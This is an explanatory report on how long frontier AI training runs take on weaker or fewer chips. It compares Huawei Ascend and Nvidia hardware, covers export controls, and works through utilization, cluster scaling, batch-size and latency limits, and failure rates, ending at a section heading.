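# Training Frontier AI Models on Weaker Chips: Training Time, Iteration Speed and Obsolescence

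## What does training a frontier model require of the hardware?

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Frontier models are those among the most capable of their time or trained with the most computing. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and adjusting them takes so much arithmetic that developers spread the work over tens of thousands of specialised processors (called accelerators or AI chips) for weeks or months. Most developers prefer to train on chips from the American company Nvidia.

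Not everyone can get the best chips, or enough of them. Chinese companies have been under US export controls since 2022 and use a mixture of Nvidia chips and domestic ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Smaller and publicly funded laboratories elsewhere often make do with hardware that is several years old. How much this matters depends on what the chips have to do.

### From experiments to release

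A developer's researchers first test designs and data mixtures on smaller versions of the model and check whether an improvement at one size holds at the next. These trials and other supporting work can use more computing than the final training run. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the final run uses perhaps a fifth of a program's total computing, or less.

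Pre-training is the long and expensive stage of that final run. The model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each one from those before it. After every batch, the chips calculate how each parameter should change to improve the predictions. They must exchange results before starting the next batch, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

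Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts. This is inference, the ordinary running of a model, and separate copies of the model can do it on separate groups of chips. Post-training can also substantially improve a model without a new pre-training run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its V4-Flash model in the summer of 2026, it kept the design and size of the April preview. DeepSeek reported that extra post-training alone raised V4-Flash's scores well above those of the larger V4-Pro preview on several agent and coding benchmarks.

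After release, serving users also takes chips, so a lab with a small stock has to choose between that and starting its next round of experiments.

### Counting the work

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The standard estimate for pre-training is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

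The six comes from the two parts of a training step. To make a prediction, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for an average token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 10²⁵ FLOP. If every token had used all the parameters, training on the same text would have taken 33 times as much computation. The formula leaves out several things, including attention (the operation that relates tokens to one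 another) and the routing of tokens between experts, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham trust it only to the order of magnitude.

### What makes a chip strong or weak

The main figure quoted for an AI chip is its peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is still a common point of comparison, peaks at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (1 PFLOP/s), according to the hardware list in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

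That figure is for 16-bit numbers, such as those in BF16, a common training format. FP8 uses eight bits per number and FP4 uses four. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and a chip with circuits for them typically works about twice as fast each time the length halves. However, they are rounded more coarsely, and rounding errors can disrupt a training run. DeepSeek trains in FP8, which Huawei's newer Ascend 950 handles natively and its older Ascend 910C does not. Speeds are comparable only within the same format. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, lists the Ascend 950 at 2 PFLOP/s in FP4 but 1 PFLOP/s in FP8, so the lower figure applies to an FP8 run. Nvidia's headline speeds can also assume that the chip skips some of the calculations. The "dense" speed, which assumes it skips none, is a safer guide for training.

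High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the processor with data. It sits in stacks right beside the processor, connected by thousands of tiny wires. Its capacity limits how much of the model fits on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills 2 terabytes, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more memory for the corrections and other working data. Meituan's chips had less than 80 gigabytes each, and the company named memory as its main bottleneck.

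Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, is 3.3 terabytes per second on the H100. It tends to limit inference more than training, because a chip generating text has to read the parameters again for each new token, whereas in training it can read them once and apply them to a large batch. A chip with slow arithmetic but decent memory bandwidth can therefore be reasonably good for answering users, or for generating answers during reinforcement learning, but poor for pre-training.

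Training also requires fast links between chips, because the arithmetic units sit idle when data arrive late. Nvidia's own connection, NVLink, carries up to 900 gigabytes per second to and from each H100, while PCIe 4.0, an ordinary connection inside servers, carries 64. Delays are a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, because the experts are on different chips and tokens constantly move between them.

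Software divides the calculation among the chips, schedules it and moves the data, so it determines how much of the hardware's capability a developer can use. Nvidia's system, CUDA, came out twelve years before Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which appeared in 2019. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman reported developers' complaints that CANN crashed often, had bugs and was poorly documented. Huawei was sending teams of engineers to large customers to help them move their code to CANN. Epoch AI still rated CANN far less mature than CUDA in 2026.

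### The training-time formula

The length of a run follows from one division:

**training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization × uptime)**

The number of chips includes only those used in this run, which may be far fewer than the company owns. Peak speed is the chip's dense speed in the numerical format the run uses.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic while the run is progressing. It never comes close to 100%. In tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, H100s reached only 70–75% of their peak on matrix multiplication alone, the operation Nvidia built them for, and in a real run chips also spend time waiting for memory and for other chips. Huawei reported about 30% for a well-tuned run of its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors.

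Uptime is the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress. When a machine fails, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and loses the work done since. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume uptime of 40–75% for a large Ascend cluster, but nobody has published a measurement. Their range also subtracts communication delays, which measured utilization normally accounts for already, so it may count part of the loss twice.

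A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 39 days on 10,000 chips with a peak of 1 PFLOP/s each, assuming 40% utilization and 75% uptime. Together the chips deliver 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 0.75, or 3 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second, so the run takes 3.3 million seconds.

### Slower chips, fewer chips, immature software

If each chip in the example were half as fast, the run would take 77 days. It would also take 77 days with only 5,000 of the original chips, or with all 10,000 if poor software cut utilization from 40% to 20%. These factors multiply, so a lab with all three problems would need 309 days.

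These handicaps need different remedies, although people often group them as "worse chips" because they all delay training. A lab with slow chips can try to use more of them, but that requires more power, cabling and communication. A lab with few chips, even if they are excellent and run smoothly, can finish a big run by waiting, but it has little capacity left for anything else in the meantime. Immature software takes up engineers' time as well as machine time, and it is the only handicap that can shrink on chips already installed. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilization by half, but it gives no baseline for either figure, which makes them hard to use.

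These kinds of gap overlap, since slow links and limited memory also lower utilization, and software can't fully compensate for them. It still helps to identify which kind of gap a figure describes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the speed on paper. That amounts to roughly 25 times less total computing power, before accounting for software.

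### Who faces these limits

A university or public laboratory with an old Nvidia cluster has slow chips, and usually few of them, but it can use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has less than a third of the H100's peak speed at 16 bits. For a Chinese company that trains on Nvidia hardware, the main problem is having too few chips. If it moves to Huawei's Ascend, it also has to work with slower chips and less mature software. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

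As of early December 2026, Nvidia can apply for US licences to sell China the H200 and weaker chips, while applications for the newer Blackwell generation face a presumption of denial. The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100. The dividing line in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) works out to about 1.3 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, together with a cap on memory bandwidth. The US government has approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese firms, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, but China restricts their import. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

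A licence doesn't guarantee that the chips reach a data center. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The rules are also still changing. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim rule against the workaround of using advanced chips remotely in third countries' data centers. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that a defense bill before Congress would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

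### What counts as frontier-scale

Whether a lab can train a frontier-scale model depends a good deal on how "frontier scale" is defined. One common definition is a fixed amount of training compute, 10²⁶ FLOP, which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set as the threshold for reporting a model to the government. Epoch AI instead uses a definition that changes as larger models are released, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute at the time of its release.

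A fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP gets easier to reach every year as chips improve and accumulate, and any lab that keeps adding them will eventually cross it. Under the moving definition, a model must rank in the top ten on the day it is released, and the compute this requires rises with the spending of the richest developers. A lab with a slow training run might therefore start with a plan that would put it in the top ten and be overtaken by ten others before the run ends.

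Neither definition measures what a model can do. Western commentators have described Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot, as frontier-class. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the fixed threshold. (The bare formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵.) Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so they assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

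On the cluster in the example above, a run of K3's estimated size would take 93 days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 386 days. A developer would see weaker chips as an inconvenience for the first run but would question whether to start the second at all.

Even then, the length of the run is not the only concern. Chip failures and software crashes could prevent the lab from finishing. If it does finish, the model may no longer be competitive, because rivals will have had the same 93 or 386 days to improve theirs. The lab also gives up some research during the run, because the run ties up its best chips and its experiments have to wait for the others.

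## How much longer does a training run take on weaker chips?

A frontier training run takes roughly eight to ten times as long on Huawei's newest Ascend chips as on an equal number of Nvidia's best chips. Slower arithmetic accounts for about a factor of five. The rest is because large Ascend clusters lose more of their time to waiting, failures and restarts.

### One Ascend against one Nvidia chip

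Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that share a processor but have different memory. The 950PR is for the first stage of inference, when a model reads its prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is for text generation and training. Huawei executive Xu (2025) announced the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026 in the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

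Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 PFLOP/s in FP4, almost seven times the 2 PFLOP/s peak of Huawei's Ascend 950. In FP8, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips are about four years behind.

The FP4 ratio overstates the gap for a lab that trains in FP8 or a 16-bit format. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put the gap in raw arithmetic speed at about five to one when both chips use the same format. That implies about 5 PFLOP/s for the B300 in FP8. Its FP4 speed is 2.7 times as high, although moving from FP8 to FP4 usually only doubles a chip's speed.

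The Ascend 950 seems to be slower at 16 bits than the 910C it replaces. Xu gave no 16-bit speed for the 950, but the usual halving from FP8 would make it 0.5 PFLOP/s. A system of 384 910Cs delivers 300 PFLOP/s, or 0.78 PFLOP/s each. A lab therefore gains training speed from the 950 only if it can train in FP8. The new processor is also smaller, with two pieces of silicon of about 400 mm² each instead of two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that large pieces more often contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from Taiwan's TSMC.

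Buyers may not get the full specification either. Shan and Patel (2026) say in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet it, so Huawei sorts them into grades and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory each, not the 144 Xu announced.

### The gap in 2027

Epoch AI expects the on-paper gap per chip to reach about 17.5 to one in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. That ratio compares a Rubin chip at 35 PFLOP/s in FP4 with the Ascend 950 at 2 PFLOP/s. The Rubin number is roughly what Epoch AI's other figures imply. The ratio therefore appears to leave out the next Ascend, the 960, which Xu had scheduled for late 2027.

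In September 2026 Huawei brought that chip forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Huawei also doubled the FP4 speed it promises for the 960PR (Shilov, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, 2026). Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) gives 120,000 PFLOP/s for a cluster of 15,488 chips, or 7.7 PFLOP/s per chip, presumably in FP4. That speed would cut Rubin's lead to about 4.5 to one.

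Faster FP4 doesn't help a lab that pre-trains in FP8. Xu's roadmap listed the Ascend 960 at 2 PFLOP/s in FP8, twice the speed of the 950, which would halve training times if nothing else changed. The gap in memory bandwidth hardly changes. The B300 has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT today, and Rubin's 22 terabytes per second is about 2.3 times the 960DT's 9.6, a figure reported in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

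Epoch AI's full report put Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030. A week after the announcement of Xu's new roadmap, Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) still projected a lag of around four years through 2030. A lag in years is a steadier measure than a ratio of speeds, which jumps whenever either company launches a chip. Epoch AI measures the lag by when an Ascend chip will match a given Nvidia chip. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, and the first Ascend to come close to it is the 970, which the roadmap scheduled for late 2028.

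### Why the ratio depends on the job

According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia builds into 72-chip racks. They found the ratio reasonable for inference but much too favorable to Huawei for pre-training.

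The 950DT and the GB300 are closest in memory, where the GB300 has about twice the capacity and twice the bandwidth. The smaller gap helps Huawei in inference, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300 generates text 2.9 to 3.3 times as fast as a 950DT. They give a rounder range of three to five times for inference and raw arithmetic together. The 950DT uses about the same energy per generated token as the GB300, while the older 910C uses about three times as much.

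In pre-training, weaker chips are slower by the full gap in arithmetic speed, and communication delays and failures widen that gap. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of either a 950DT or a 910C. These ratios come from modeling the systems, not from side-by-side tests.

On these estimates, DeepSeek's 16,000 accelerators would do the work of about 5,000 GB300s when answering users, but only 1,600 to 2,000 in pre-training. Applying Liang's ratio to a pre-training run would therefore underestimate its length by more than half. For reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, the equivalent would be closer to 5,000.

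The cost of the hardware also depends on the job. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. For pre-training, a buyer would need eight to ten 950DTs to replace one B300. They would cost $160,000 to $200,000, four to five times the price of the B300.

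In 2020, before the export controls on AI chips, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* that relying on older chips multiplies both the cost and the time of training.

### A run the size of Kimi K3, step by step

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size in about 49 days. The training-time formula gives the same answer:

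1. The run requires 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. At 0.5 PFLOP/s each, the 50,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
3. Utilization of 30% leaves 7.5 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second while the run is progressing.
4. Uptime of 75% brings the average over the whole period down to 5.6 × 10¹⁸.
5. Dividing the work by this speed gives 4.27 million seconds, or 49 days.

The 30% comes from Huawei's result for Pangu Ultra. The chip speed is an inference from the 49-day figure. A speed of 0.5 PFLOP/s, likely the 950DT's 16-bit speed, reproduces that figure, but only with uptime of 75%, the top of the range that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider plausible. Their central estimate therefore seems to be for a cluster that rarely breaks down.

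They estimate that the same run would take around five days on 50,000 GB300s. Each GB300 would then average 1.1 PFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, ten times as much as a 950DT. If the GB300's 16-bit peak is 2.5 PFLOP/s, as the five-to-one ratio implies, it would average about 44% of that peak over the whole run, about twice the 950DT's 22.5%.

Five days is fast but believable. According to the newsletter article *NVIDIA Trains 671B-Parameter MoE Model Across 8,192 GPUs*, Nvidia reached about 1.65 PFLOP/s per chip when training DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. At that rate, 50,000 chips would finish the K3-sized run in 3.4 days without interruptions. Before Nvidia improved its software, it got 1.09 PFLOP/s from the same hardware, and at that rate the run would take 5.1 days. However, Nvidia did part of the calculation in an 8-bit format, and keeping 50,000 chips busy is harder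 than keeping 8,192 busy.

### What would change the 49 days

Training in FP8 would double the 950DT's peak speed to 1 PFLOP/s. The run would take 25 days if utilization stayed at 30%, but utilization would probably fall because faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time chips spend waiting for one another. At 30% utilization, arithmetic at full speed would take up only 30% of the running time. If FP8 halved that part and left the rest unchanged, the run would take 42 days. The true figure should lie between 25 and 42 days, since FP8 also reduces the amount of data the chips have to move.

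Reliability matters just as much. If uptime were 40%, the low end of the plausible range, the 16-bit run would take 93 days. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham give an overall range of 33 to 146 days. They don't say which values produce each end, but the last two rows of this table show combinations that would.

| Peak speed per chip | Utilization | Uptime | Days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
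| 0.5 PFLOP/s (16-bit) | 30% | 75% | 49 |
| 1 PFLOP/s (FP8) | 30% | 75% | 25 |
| 0.5 PFLOP/s | 30% | 40% | 93 |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 30% | 40% | 46 |
| 0.5 PFLOP/s | 45% | 75% | 33 |
| 0.5 PFLOP/s | 19% | 40% | 146 |

The slowest 16-bit run in the table takes more than four times as long as the fastest, on identical chips. Much of that difference depends on software, and experts disagree about how good Huawei's is. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and note that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its low-level libraries in September 2026. If they are right, the shorter times are more likely. But they tested a 950PR, the inference version of the chip, and a test of one chip can't show how often a cluster of 50,000 would stall.

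The amount of training text is a further unknown: twice the assumed 35 trillion tokens would take twice as long.

A lab can also calculate how many chips it needs to meet a deadline. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that a K3-sized run would need about 27,000 950DTs to finish in 90 days, or 81,000 in 30 days.

### Larger runs

Kimi K3 took much less compute to train than the largest American models. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 20 times the estimate for K3.

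The next table applies the assumptions behind the 49-day estimate to all three cluster sizes. The smallest cluster has as many chips as DeepSeek's reported allocation. The largest Ascend cluster matches the data center DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia, where it plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The GB300 column scales up the five-day estimate.

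| Training compute | 16,000 Ascend 950DTs | 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 50,000 GB300s | 950DTs needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Kimi K3, estimated) | 154 days | 49 days | 15 days | 5 days | 27,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.8 years | 206 days | 64 days | 21 days | 114,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, estimated) | 8.8 years | 2.8 years | 322 days | 104 days | 572,000 |

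A cluster of 50,000 950DTs is therefore practical for training a K3-sized model, but not one the size of Grok 4. Finishing the larger run in 90 days would take over 500,000 chips, far more than the roughly 320,000 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Training in FP8 could at best halve the number of chips needed. The 322-day estimate for DeepSeek's planned site is optimistic because it assumes that 160,000 chips run as smoothly as 50,000.

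The biggest American sites are larger than China's and have faster chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At the 40% utilization and 75% uptime of the earlier H100-class example, it could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of that capacity. If the site held only Ascend 950s, it would have about 210,000 of them and would need eight months for the same run. Neither company is likely to give a whole site to one run, but the comparison shows how a gap in cluster size adds to the gap per chip.

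Grok 4 dates from 2025, and leading labs may have done larger training runs since then, but they seldom disclose their training compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year of that growth, a run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would take 14 years on the cluster of 50,000 950DTs and 17 months on 50,000 GB300s, so even a lab with the best chips would need many more of them.

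## Can a lab make up for weaker chips by using more of them?

At the sizes Chinese labs train today, doubling the number of chips nearly halves the length of a pre-training run. A lab with slower chips can therefore make up much of the difference by using more of them, if it can get them. But larger clusters break down more often, and reinforcement learning includes waiting time that extra chips barely shorten. The biggest constraint in 2026 is that Huawei can't make enough chips.

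### The case for quantity

In September 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company was relying on clusters of its weaker chips to get the computing power that US sanctions had put out of reach, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025). Huawei projected that its next system, with 8,192 Ascend chips, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack, which holds 72 Rubin chips. Huawei would be using 114 times as many chips, so by its own figures each Rubin would have about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend.

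Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Ascend chips were a generation behind American ones but that clusters of them could compensate. In November he predicted an oversupply of computing power (Caixin Global, 2025). The head of Huawei's cloud business has rejected the idea that China needs advanced chips to lead in AI. His plan, translated in Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*, is to pool chips in large systems and run them on China's plentiful green power.

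The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, as a warning to the United States. He argued that the 7-nanometre chips China could already make were good enough, and that power and construction would limit the largest clusters more than chips would. China builds power plants much faster than the United States, so he thought it might outbuild American labs. To do so, China would have to produce the chips in quantity, and its labs would have to get them to work together.

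### Splitting a run across chips

A lab can divide a training run in four ways, and large runs combine them. With data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch and then add up their corrections. Tensor parallelism cuts up the large matrices inside each layer, so several chips share one multiplication and combine their partial results. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips.

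Some chips in a pipeline sit idle while it fills and empties. If the pipeline has *p* stages and the lab feeds the batch through in *m* portions, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. With 8 stages and 32 portions, they are idle 18% of the time. Newer schedules postpone some of the calculations to fill these gaps.

Communication is harder to avoid. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much data each method moves. In data parallelism, every copy of the model must receive about two numbers per parameter after each batch, regardless of how many copies there are. If a lab doubles the number of copies and keeps the batch size the same, each copy does half as much arithmetic but receives just as much data. With enough chips, each chip spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

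Extra chips still help at that point, but each one adds less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would do only four to five times the work.

Slow chips have an advantage in networking because they need less data per second to run at full speed. Each Ascend 950 has a link of about 1 terabyte per second to its neighbours. This is slightly faster than the link of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which does about five times as much arithmetic per second.

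### The critical batch size

A lab can limit communication overhead by increasing the batch size as it adds copies of the model, so that each copy does as much arithmetic between exchanges as before. This works only up to the critical batch size.

A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, which allows a bigger step, but once the estimate is accurate, more text adds little. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues proposed this formula:

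**improvement per step = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

At the critical batch size, a step achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a related formula for the amount of text a run needs to reach a given quality:

**training tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)**

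The next table applies this to a run that takes 110 days on 10,000 chips with a batch one tenth of the critical size. The assumptions are that the lab enlarges the batch in proportion to the number of chips and loses nothing to communication between them.

| Chips | Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Days | Training tokens ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 110 | 1.1 |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.5 |
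| 100,000 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

Increasing the number of chips from 10,000 to 100,000 shortens the training run by 90 days. A further increase to a million saves another nine days, and the run then uses over five times as much computation.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows during a training run, so a lab can start with small batches and enlarge them later. McCandlish and colleagues linked the critical batch size to how well the model predicts text, but Bergsma and colleagues found that it depends on the amount of training text, not the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a new formula to a large set of runs, and its results match the earlier findings on the critical batch size.

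For a run on 35 trillion tokens, the amount LongCat used, the limit is probably far off. Bergsma and colleagues quote a formula by Zhang and colleagues for the batch size at which a run needs 20% more text than the minimum: 22.91 × tokens^0.47. It gives about 53 million tokens per batch, although the formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters and may not hold at this scale. If each copy of the model used 1,000 chips, a cluster of 50,000 would have 50 copies, and each would process about a million tokens between exchanges. With four times as many chips, each copy would still process over 250,000 tokens.

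Labs with weak chips tend to build small models trained on extra text. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that such a model can be the best choice for a developer in a hurry, because each training step is faster and the model can use larger batches.

### The latency limit

Even with unlimited chips, a run can't be infinitely fast. Each step has to wait for the one before it, and so does each layer within a step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results take at least 9 microseconds, however small the pieces are. In their simplified model, each layer needs two such multiplications to make a prediction and two to work out the corrections:

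**shortest possible run = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × 4 × layers × latency**

Training a 100-layer model on 35 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 8.75 million steps. Latency makes each step last at least 3.6 milliseconds, so the minimum training time is just under nine hours. The K3-sized run on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days, or about half a second per step, so latency doesn't limit its speed.

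Latency matters more for larger models, which have more layers and need more text. Assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the largest run that fits into a given time. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, it is:

**largest run in FLOP = (6 ÷ 320) × (batch size ÷ layers × duration ÷ latency)²**

With the batch size and number of layers above, a three-month run can use at most about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10³⁰ if the chips are to work efficiently. The formula doesn't include chip speed, so slow chips face the same latency limit as fast ones, as long as their network responds as quickly. The limit falls with the square of latency, so ten times the latency would reduce the largest run a hundredfold, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is still 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

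Network and memory bandwidth become a constraint sooner. In simulations of three-month runs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that H100s begin to lose much of their efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older and much slower A100 holds out slightly longer, to 3 × 10²⁸, because its network is faster relative to its arithmetic. The still older V100 has a much slower network and reaches its limit at 3 × 10²⁷. The obstacle to building a large cluster is therefore slow links rather than slow arithmetic.

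A shorter deadline also lowers these thresholds. In their formulas, the largest efficient run is proportional to the square of the available time, so a lab that wants to finish in one month instead of three reaches the limit at about a ninth of the compute.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and they assume chips never fail. If batch sizes can grow as quickly as DeepSeek's early experiments suggested, the H100 threshold rises to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Even the lower figure of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is about 800 times the estimate for Kimi K3. A lab using Ascends would run out of chips long before it reached that scale.

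### Failures grow with the cluster

If every chip has the same chance of failing each day, a cluster with ten times as many chips has failures ten times as often. The same is true of cables and switches. According to an estimate quoted in *MCCL* (2026), a cluster of 100,000 chips with network links that last five years on average would have its first failure in less than half an hour.

The best-known record of interruptions comes from Meta's Llama 3. Its 54-day run on up to 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, but automatic recovery kept the run going over 90% of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for larger clusters at Meta, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives them for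 a small cluster of Nvidia's B200s.

| Cluster | Average time between failures | Failures per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s | 3.2 days | 0.6 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 0.5 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 0.3 |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 0.8 |

The last column assumes eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU cluster. The rates differ by less than a factor of three while the number of chips varies 200-fold, so a fixed rate per chip is a fair approximation. But the largest cluster does worse than you would expect from its size alone.

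Recovery also takes longer in a large cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the chips takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart of the larger cluster takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, an uptime of 44%. On 32,000 GPUs, uptime was 95–97%.

Data parallelism keeps several copies of the model. When a chip fails, Meta's solution restarts only the copy that chip belongs to, while the others continue training. This cuts the stoppage to three minutes and raises uptime to 80%. Tests on 256 GPUs showed no meaningful loss of model quality.

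An Ascend cluster needs eight to ten times as many chips as a GB300 cluster to train at the same speed, so it is likely to have many more failures. If Ascends failed as often as the chips in Meta's two larger clusters, a cluster of 50,000 would stop every 36 to 100 minutes. Losing ten minutes each time would reduce its uptime to 72–90%. An equally fast cluster of 5,000 GB300s would stop every 6 to 17 hours and lose less than 3% of its time. The 75% uptime used in the 49-day estimate therefore assumes that Ascends are about as reliable as Nvidia's chips.

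Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A larger cluster is also more likely to include a slow chip, and all the other chips have to wait for it.

### Waiting for the longest answer

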